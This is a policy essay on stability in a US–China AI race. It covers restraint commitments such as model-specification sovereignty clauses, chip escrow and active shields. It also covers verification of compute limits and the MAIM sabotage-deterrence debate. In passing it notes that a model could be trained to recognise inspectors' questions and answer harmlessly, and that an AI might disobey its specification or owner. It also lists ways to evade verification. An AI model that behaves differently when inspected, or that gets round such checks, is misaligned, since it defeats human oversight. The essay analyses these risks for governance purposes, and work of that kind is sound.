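**Diplomacy.** Regular talks give a rival some evidence of what American officials want, and can draw attention to uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as eradicating diseases. They also let Washington find out whether its promises are working, which it might otherwise learn only from an attack. But private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive government would give them too. And they describe the intentions of today's officials, who may be out of office by the time the United States has a decisive advantage.

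**Rules for AI models.** A *model specification* is a document describing how a developer wants its AI to behave. American developers could add a clause on respecting other countries' sovereignty, which the United States already promised to do in the UN Charter. A model with this clause would resemble treaty-following AI, which refuses orders that would break a treaty. The government could record whenever anyone removed the clause, limit access to model versions without it, and require a public process for changing it.

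A government in a hurry could still bypass those rules, and the model might not follow the clause. Spending on making models follow their specifications would also be weak evidence of restraint, because companies and governments want obedient models whatever their intentions. The clause would also have to cover models that the armed forces buy. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a promise that applied only to government-built AI would miss many of the systems that worry a rival.

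**Appointments.** A president could give senior military and political posts to people who have shown over a long career that they care about state sovereignty. But foreign governments may not know enough about these people to be reassured, and the next president could replace them all.

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in secret Special Access Programs. For some of them, the defence secretary can restrict information to a few members and staff of Congress's defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending these limits for weapons developed with AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They also suggest giving the Pentagon's policy chief, who helps to oversee these programmes, a role in talks with rivals.

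More people in Washington could then object to a planned attack, but Beijing would not see the secret reports and could not tell whether anyone had objected. New rules for AI-derived weapons might also suggest that the United States was close to having such weapons, which could speed up the race or provoke the attack the rules were meant to prevent.

**War powers.** The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking it. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. In 2011 government lawyers argued that air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities, and in 2018 they argued that strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration argued that it did not need congressional approval to bomb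 Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

A law that required the president to consult Congress before a first strike would give opponents of the strike a chance to stop it, and would make it riskier for the president to ignore them. The law would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack that AI systems completed in an hour might meet neither condition.

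Covert action is a bigger gap. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or report afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline and require notice to more committees. None of this would help a rival if Congress supported the attack.

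Patell and Guest write only about American restraint, and several of their measures would not suit China. A Chinese promise to consult the legislature would reassure few people in Washington, because the Communist Party controls the legislature. If China took the lead in AI, it would probably have to rely more on deposits and technical limits.

### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that could bind a state more tightly. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these mechanisms today, and they are not sure that it should.

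In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party holds assets that the owner loses if it breaks a promise. For example, the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips have an advantage over money because the United States could leave them with the host indefinitely and still benefit from them. If the host had to return the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive A could wait until then and break its promise. In the worked example, a ten-year guarantee of a third of the pie is worth slightly less than 2 to B today, so B attacks. But if B expects to have caught up with A by the time the guarantee ends, ten years is enough to prevent the attack. Patell and Guest suggest that a deposit might at least give the rival time to catch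 up or the two sides time to negotiate.

Making the deposit large enough is difficult. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a million H100 chips cost $31 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the American economy produces in a year. Losing them would hurt the United States much more if they did work that it could not move elsewhere, and very little if it had plenty of chips at home. The deposit could grow with the economy. It could also consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though the threat of losing them seems unlikely to stop a government that could dominate the world.

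A state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force from the country hosting them. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at once. But the host could do nothing if the United States had already used the chips to design its weapons and no longer needed them. The host would also have to protect the models running on its soil from spies, including its own.

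### Weapons that can only answer an attack

In the 1980s, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed *active shields*, which are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. For instance, a system might fire only after its sensors detect an attack, or a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that stop individuals from using them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the state that owns it.

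A rival would need to know that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the owner was not building ordinary weapons as replacements. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the owner could still attack with the rest.

Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating what counts as an attack, each side would favour tests it secretly knew how to beat.

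A limit on where a weapon can operate is easier to agree on and harder to fool, because the weapon only has to determine its own position. But a missile that can never enter the rival's airspace is useless for retaliation, so neither nuclear power could accept that limit on its deterrent. The limit would suit interceptors and other local defences better.

### Penalties that trigger themselves

With *automatic degradation*, a state would itself hold the assets it put up as a deposit, and they would lock or destroy themselves if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres.

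The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar penalty. If any participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A penalty that acts on a machine would not need other governments to enforce it.

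The switch would, however, let China shut down American data centres without firing a shot, by faking evidence of an American first strike. An override would protect against false alarms, but an aggressive government could also use it to keep its systems running during a real first strike. Without an override, one faulty sensor could cripple the country's defences. The United States could also build new systems without the switch. The switch could be designed to shut down the existing systems in response to such a breach, but only if it could detect the new ones.

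### How much reassurance is enough

B is unlikely to be certain that A will become dominant or that A would abuse its position. If B were certain of both, all these mechanisms would look weak. Without that certainty, Patell and Guest argue, restraint only has to keep B's fear below the level at which B would attack.

In the worked example, suppose B sees a 25 percent chance that A's power will jump. Without any promise, peace is worth 3.7 to B, slightly less than the 4 it expects from war. A promise of a third of the pie makes up the difference if B sees a 40 percent chance that A will keep it. If B puts the chance of the jump at 50 percent, it needs to be 80 percent confident that A will keep the promise. A package of imperfect measures could plausibly make B 40 percent confident, but probably not 80 percent. States therefore have reason to begin early, while a decisive advantage still looks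 unlikely.

However, Patell and Guest's restraint protects only a rival's survival, and B wanted at least a third of the pie. If a promise of survival were worth only a tenth of the pie each year, peace would be worth 1.9 to B, and it would attack. If war cost B 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth only 2, and a ninth of the pie would be enough to prevent war.

Nuclear war would be far more destructive than that, so a believable promise of survival might well be enough to prevent an open attack. Such a promise would do less to prevent sabotage, because a Chinese government that trusted the United States not to destroy it could still fear losing influence.

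### Whether restraint gives too much away

Although many Americans would see a promise to a rival as a concession, Patell and Guest argue that its purpose is to protect the United States from a war that would do the country immense harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Restraint also lets American companies keep their lead, so Washington would give up less than it would under a limit on development.

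A state that can bind itself also becomes easier to pressure. Once China knew that the United States could make a believable promise about AI, it could demand further promises, on Taiwan or trade, and hint at an attack if refused. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and suggest developing only mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A clause in a model specification can be that specific, but a deposit of chips cannot, because the host could hold the chips as security for any promise the two governments chose to add.

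Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" more broadly. They want the United States to take on fewer military commitments abroad and concentrate on its economy. In their view, China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival, because the United States has a nuclear deterrent. They favor fewer trade restrictions on China, partly to secure access to critical minerals.

Over time, such a policy could give the United States a record of restraint to back its promises, which it now lacks. But CSIS's essay also favours lighter regulation and heavy investment to build up American AI, which would do nothing to slow the shift in power. Bringing troops home is also weak evidence of what a dominant United States would do later, since a country with a decisive advantage might not need foreign bases to use it.

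### Relying less on promises

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. The most important part of his plan is *resilience*, the ability to withstand attacks and keep working. It includes stronger cyber defences, dispersed AI facilities and secure means of retaliation.

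Mazarr thinks promises can play a smaller part because he expects AI to change the balance of power gradually and unevenly. He argues that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest, since it takes time to test new scientific ideas and build factories for new weapons. If he is right, the commitment problem is much milder, as in the version of the worked example where the shift took six years. He acknowledges that leaders could still act on a belief in sudden change. American officials who say that every month of their lead counts do not seem to expect a gradual process.

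*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It proposes that the United States protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues also discusses rewards, such as sharing technology, that make peace more attractive to a state considering an attack.

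American resilience does not by itself reassure China. If the United States made its data centres impossible to disrupt, China would have less hope of stopping America's rise by force, but as much reason as before to fear it. Work on countering Chinese weapons could increase that fear if it also threatened China's ability to retaliate.

China's own resilience would help more, because China would not have to trust anyone to benefit from it. Suppose better defences limit A's future chance of winning to 0.75 instead of 0.9. B can then secure 0.15 of the pie each year by threatening to fight, and needs A's promise only for the rest of its third. Breaking the promise would gain A about 1.8 years of the pie instead of 3.3, so a much smaller forfeit would deter A from breaking it. The United States would have to tolerate Chinese work on hiding missiles, hardening command networks and protecting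 data centres, even though this would also make China harder to defeat in a war.

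## Checking that the others comply

A limit on AI reassures a rival only if the rival would discover a breach in time to respond. In the worked example, spreading A's rise in power over six years keeps the peace only if B can tell within months whether A is sticking to the schedule. *Verification* means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

Checking the products companies release isn't enough to verify compliance, because a state can keep its best models to itself or train a model to recognise an inspector's questions and give harmless answers.

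Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a procedure for checking work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Each state declares its large collections of chips and what it uses them for. The other side then tries to answer four questions:

- Did the declared chips do the work that their owner reported?
- Does that work obey the agreement?
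- Did the same chips also do something that the owner left out?
- Does the state have chips that it never declared?

A state that cheats has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false reports but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre. The chance of detection is then 30 percent, and better checks on declared sites won't raise it.

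### Finding the chips

Inspectors could track chips more easily than electricity, which has many other uses, or software, which takes up almost no space. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think following chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many buildings.

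A chip registry would record each chip when it left the factory, and inspectors could select it for a random check until its owner destroyed it. The registry would need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan, and a census of chips already sold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that the census would find most of those chips, because a few large companies own them and already keep records for export controls. But a government could order its companies to falsify those records.

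Even a small gap in the registry would matter. If it missed one percent of four million chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, a state could have 40,000 hidden chips. Running at half their rated speed, they would reach MIRI's proposed training ceiling in about 14 hours.

Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing. Those 40,000 chips would draw up to 28 megawatts, plus power for cooling. An unexplained new site of that size might attract attention, but a state could hide the chips in an existing industrial plant, such as an aluminium smelter, which can use several hundred megawatts.

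Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. It would sign each answer with a secret digital key. If a state extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

### What random inspections can achieve

Suppose a state declares 300 data centres and breaks the agreement at five of them. Inspectors choose 30 at random and recognise a breach wherever they find one. The chance that they miss all five is:

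(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) × (267/297) × (266/296) ≈ 0.59

Inspectors therefore have about a 41 percent chance of finding a breach in one round and about an 88 percent chance over four independent rounds.

They could raise this to 92 percent by never visiting the same site twice. But the state could then move its forbidden work to sites they had already visited, so it is safer to draw a new sample from all 300 sites each time.

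Detection is less likely if the breach is concentrated at fewer sites or hard to recognise. A state that cheated at only one site would face a 10 percent chance of detection in each round, or 34 percent over four. If it cheated at five sites but inspectors recognised a breach on only half their visits to those sites, the chances would be 23 percent in one round and 64 percent over four. The largest data centres can do the most forbidden work, so inspectors should visit them more often. Inspectors would also need cameras and seals between visits, because a large cluster can finish a training run in weeks.

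None of these rounds could reveal a site the state had never declared. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

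Inspectors will sometimes find something suspicious that doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving to a closer investigation, a temporary halt at the site or a partial penalty. An agreement could require governments to report violations on their territory, which would help distinguish a company's breach from its government's. If a government failed to report a violation it should have noticed, the other side would have reason to suspect that the government was involved.

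### Working out what the chips did

Inspectors who have counted a state's chips also need to know what the chips have been computing. One way to check is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on trusted computers and see whether they get roughly the same result. A dishonest developer might invent a training history that passes this test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect such fakes.

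Repeating declared work doesn't show that the developer declared everything. To check this, inspectors would have to account for the chips' time. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent, the other 720,000 chip-hours might have been idle or used for a secret project. On H100 chips running at half speed, that is enough time for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly above MIRI's ceiling.

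Power meters and other sensors could narrow that margin by revealing chips that drew more power than their declared work needed. Network taps could go further by copying a random sample of the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the owner's reports.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than a finished model does when it receives questions and sends back text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication.

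### Staff and spies

States could set up whistleblower programmes and interview engineers without waiting for new technology. A large AI project employs many people who might reveal a breach. But an engineer who reported a secret military project to foreigners would risk prison in China or the United States, and a government could staff such a project with a small, loyal team.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites and for changes in how researchers behave. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that could be a similar clue, though many companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

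Intelligence can also lead to an attack instead of a complaint. Israel discovered a reactor that Syria was building in secret and bombed it in 2007. The IAEA investigated afterwards.

The readiness column in the table reflects what Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 and 2025.

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Readiness | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
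| Satellite images and power records | Large new sites | Available | Use existing industrial buildings or many small sites |
| Chip registry | Where most chips are | Feasible with access to factories and records | Smuggle chips or report them lost |
| Inspections | The number of chips and signs of tampering | Feasible at once if states allow access | Move the work or use undeclared sites |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the reported work took place | Needs more research and computers that both sides trust | Invent a training history |
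| Power and other sensors | Work that the owner left out | Needs more research and suitable devices | Stay within the margin of error |
| Network taps | Differences between the data exchanged and the work reported | Needs more research and suitable devices | Disguise the data |
| Slow outside connections | Prevents chips from joining a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology | Train with less communication |
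| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Feasible at once | Use a small, loyal team |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | In use | Secrecy and deception |

Using several independent methods of checking can make up for the weakness of each. If two such methods each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a breach, together they would have a 75 percent chance. The gain is smaller if one trick can defeat both.

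### Showing enough without showing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

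AI inspections could help an attacker by revealing where the chips are and how well they are protected. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But each also had submarines that the other could not easily find. A data centre cannot move, and an attacker might disable it by cutting its power. The largest data centres are already hard to hide, so declaring them would reveal less than declaring a smaller military site.

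Inspections could also help a rival copy the technology. American and Russian nuclear inspectors partly solved a similar problem under New START by counting the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. The AI equivalent would be a computer that tests a secret model and releases only "pass" or "fail".

Baker and colleagues suggest putting such computers in a room inside another room. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers in the inner room. The inspected side would control the outer room, where it would search people as they left and block radio signals. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. A million pass-or-fail answers would take up only 125 kilobytes, far too little to contain a copy of the model.

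This would not protect ideas as well as it protects weights, because an inspector could remember a valuable training method after hearing it once. It would also reveal the test result. If a government learned that its rival's model was better than expected at finding submarines, it would have more reason to attack.

Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a trial of safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

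Nuclear material is easier to inspect than AI chips. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and detect its radiation, while a chip looks the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather. It helps AI inspectors that very few factories can make the most advanced chips. But they have had only a few years to develop their methods, compared with decades for nuclear arms control.

### Chips that prove how they were used

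A *hardware-enabled guarantee* is a mechanism built into AI chips that proves or enforces limits on how they are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip.

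Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how these processors could count the calculations used to train a model on many chips:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero.
2. The processor counts the chip's calculations as it works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of how many calculations each chip has contributed so far.
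4. The receiving processor merges this with its own list. If a chip appears on both, the processor keeps only the higher figure, so that it doesn't count the same work twice.
5. The finished model comes with a signed certificate, which could state that the total was below the agreed ceiling without giving the exact number.

A developer might try to evade the ceiling by stopping training just below it and reloading the half-trained model as if it were new data. To slow this down, the processors could delay accepting any unknown data. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ calculations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take at least 30 months.

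Both sides would also have to trust the factory that made the processors. Inspectors could check a random sample against the agreed design. If someone had altered 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one in every thousand devices produced, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered device. Alternatively, each side could build its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if the two processors agreed.

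In 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that deploying the system could take two to four years if engineers could easily add it to existing chips or install it through a software update. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, they would need one to four years to change their designs, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the replacement would therefore be complete between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. An agreement reached before then would have to rely mainly on inspections, staff and intelligence.

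### Should chips report a breach or prevent it?

A guarantee processor could either report what a chip had done or block forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues argue that blocking the work would bind even a state too powerful to fear punishment. This would resemble the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest discuss. But a state that could make its own chips might gradually escape the restriction by making some without the mechanism.

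It might seem to follow that states would be less tempted to break an agreement that the chips enforced. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. It reaches this conclusion with a simple model of two equal powers:

- Each gets a value of 1 if both keep the agreement.
- If one breaks it, the other notices and they race for dominance. Winning is worth *W*.
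- The race has a probability *d* of ending in a catastrophe for both. Catastrophe and defeat are each worth 0.
- If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*.

If keeping the agreement is worth 1, breaking it is worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, where *W* is the value of winning, *d* is the risk of catastrophe, and *p* is the state's estimate of its chance of winning. A state keeps the agreement as long as breaking it is worth less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state should break the agreement only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 percent.

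If the rival notices quickly and starts racing too, *p* stays close to 50 percent and breaking the agreement is worth only about 0.68. But if the chips enforce the limits and one state secretly unlocks its own, its rival's chips stay locked. The first state might then have a 90 percent chance of winning, which would make breaking the agreement worth about 1.2. Verification alone can therefore be safer than enforcement through the chips, because it leaves the rival free to respond.

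Enforcement would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive advantage, since the rival would have no time to respond. The paper calls this implausible at present. It also acknowledges that an agreement without enforcement could collapse very quickly, because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls from 74 to 56 percent. The 10 percent risk of catastrophe comes partly from a survey of AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. If states can control their AI, the risk should be lower, perhaps 2 percent. Defeat by another country may also be better than catastrophe, and worth 0.3 instead of 0. With those two changes and winning worth 1.5 again, the threshold is 60 percent, so a fairly modest head start would tempt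 a state.

The model also assumes equal powers. If the United States thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.08 to it under the original numbers. It would then refuse an equal agreement but might accept one that gave it a slightly larger share.

Built-in enforcement could also let a government threaten to shut down its rival's data centres by withholding approval for software updates. The processors would need regular updates approved by several states, and a chip might stop working without one. The paper suggests letting a smaller group of states extend the existing software, but that might let some of them keep using old rules in secret. For agreements between the United States and China, it seems better to build chips that report breaches quickly and to leave enforcement to the governments.

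### Why training is easier to check than use

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months, and inspectors can count those chips. But a state can run the finished model on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre, because nobody can monitor copies in places they don't know about. Hardware-enabled guarantees might eventually allow wider use by encrypting the weights so that they work only on approved chips.

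Even with full access to a chip, an inspector might not know what its owner intended. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI searching a computer system for security flaws. The calculations are the same whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. With military AI, a state could also show inspectors a drone with an approved chip, then replace the chip when a war began.

A limit on training also weakens gradually as methods improve. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, a hidden cluster with one percent of the leading developers' computing power would catch up with them in about four years if they halted, but would stay behind if they kept advancing.

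Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences. Two AI powers could use that time to protect their nuclear forces, but they would have to keep revising the ceiling and looking for smaller hidden clusters.

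## Deterring a bid for dominance: the nuclear analogy and threats of sabotage

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but they can't stop it. For an agreement to hold, each government must also expect that breaking it would fail or do that government more harm than good. A government may want to deter a rival even when they have no agreement. Most ideas for deterring a rival, with or without an agreement, come from the Cold War nuclear standoff, so it helps to know what kept that standoff fairly stable and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

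### What nuclear deterrence had going for it

From the 1960s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could attack the other with nuclear weapons and expect to escape destruction. Each kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Radars and satellites could spot a large launch within minutes and show where it came from. Both governments also knew that firing a nuclear weapon would bring retaliation, but that owning thousands of warheads and improving them would not. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and hundreds of test explosions had shown leaders what a nuclear war would do.

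*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the effect of weapons that survive. Suppose that a first strike has a probability π of destroying the rival's arsenal, which would bring the attacker a gain of V. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. The attack itself costs I. The strike is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the attacker breaks even when:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

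If retaliation would do 100 units of damage and the attack itself would set the attacker back 1 unit, a gain of about 12 units justifies a strike with a 90 percent chance of working. At 50 percent the gain has to be 102, and at 10 percent it has to be 910, about nine times the damage from retaliation. Submarines keep the chance of success so low that almost no gain would justify a strike.

This calculation assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting. *Strategic Preemption* argues that this assumption fails in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. If the leader builds AGI that obeys it, the follower ends up with almost nothing, and if the leader loses control of the AGI, both states suffer. In the example, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of success, and nothing to gain from succeeding, loses 91 on average. A state would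 still strike if it would lose 95 by waiting.

The argument assumes that AGI would let its owner dominate even a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right that enough missiles would survive, the follower could still destroy the leader, and the leader would have good reason not to provoke it into doing so.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence. They judge that AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The table adapts their list and adds known consequences. It rates AI slightly more favourably than they do on visibility and attribution, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner is usually known.

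| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Threats to stop a rival's AI project | Does AI have a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation survives | Submarines outlast a first strike | Sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is good enough to block it | Weak, though nuclear retaliation probably remains |
| The punishment works | Some missiles will almost certainly get through | Sabotage may fail, or delay the project by only a few months | Uncertain |
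| The act is visible | Radars and satellites detect a launch | Buildings are visible, but better methods and new abilities are not | Partial |
| The line is clear | Firing a weapon | AI takes over AI research little by little | No |
| Each side knows who did it | A missile's path shows its origin | The owner of a project is usually obvious, but a saboteur may not be | Partial |
| The consequences are known | Two bombings and hundreds of tests | Nobody has seen a state dominate others through AI | No |
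| The weapon stays under control | A warhead does nothing until someone fires it | An AI system might act against its owner's wishes | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand the rules | Decades of doctrine and talks | Governments have no shared doctrine | No |

### The MAIM proposal

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and that no rival would trust the state's promise to behave. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable any attempt to gain sole control before it succeeded, and fear of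 sabotage would keep every state from trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the threat is practical because frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large data centres, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security. Protecting all of this would take a lot of time and effort and slow the company or country that tried.

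The proposal describes a ladder of responses. It begins with spying, moves up through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and reaches physical attacks on data centres. Several measures are supposed to stop a dispute from climbing it too quickly:

- Governments tell each other which AI projects would alarm them, and keep discussing this as the technology changes.
- They make the steps of the ladder understood in advance, so that a rival can recognise a limited act as limited.
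- They build AI data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival would see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They add inspections and checks on the location of chips, so that over time each side relies less on its spies.

As Mazarr explains, MAIM is one part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also recommends that the United States keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and make sure that nobody else reaches superintelligence first. The last aim is hard to reconcile with the threat of sabotage, because other governments would have trouble distinguishing it from a bid to get there first.

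The paper claims that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same idea, more cautiously expects it to "become the default regime". Wildeford and Delaney complain that the proposal mixes a forecast with a recommendation. In a reply beneath their article, a defender of the paper conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

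In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the forecast separately and estimates its probability. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described.

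The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So MAIM restrains the leader in three cases for every two in which sabotage leads to a confrontation. These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. But anyone who agrees with him that MAIM is fairly plausible should also take the risk of confrontation seriously.

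### Acting on uncertain warnings

MAIM requires each state to recognise when the other is making a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either could do so reliably. Intelligence agencies can follow chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much and can't be photographed. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and a government that wanted to avoid sabotage might spread false information to make its AI look weaker.

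Arnold adds that spying itself creates suspicion, because a spy who learns enough to judge a project can probably also help copy it. He also describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack its AI project, and so has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that the doctrine doesn't create the uncertainty, but it does make a mistake more dangerous. A government that has promised to act on its estimates may attack a harmless project because of a wrong estimate that a government with no plan for sabotage could tolerate for months.

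Even a fairly good warning system would make many such mistakes. Suppose that a rival is truly near the line 1 percent of the time. The system raises the alarm in 90 percent of those cases, but also in 5 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 checks:

- The rival is near the line in 100, and the system raises the alarm in 90 of them.
- The rival is not near the line in 9,900, and the system raises the alarm in 495 of them.

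Of the 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15 percent. Catching every real case would raise this share only to 17 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent. At the 5 percent rate, if the agency checked once a month and each month's errors were independent, a rival that never approached the line would still have a 46 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year.

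Waiting for a second source to confirm an alarm reduces the risk of acting on a false one, if the sources are independent. Two independent systems with the same error rates would be right 77 percent of the time when both raised the alarm, though requiring both to do so would miss 19 percent of real cases. But two agencies that both rely on reports of chip deliveries could easily make the same mistake.

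A government might attack even if it understood all this. Suppose that falling under a rival's control would be ten times as bad as the consequences of sabotaging the rival's project. If the alarm has a 15 percent chance of being right, the expected harm from waiting is 1.5 times the harm from sabotage (0.15 × 10), so the government would attack knowing that the warning was probably false. If sabotage worked only half the time, domination would have to be more than 13 times as bad to justify an attack, so the same government would hold back. Doubt about whether sabotage works therefore weakens the threat but also makes a mistaken attack less likely.

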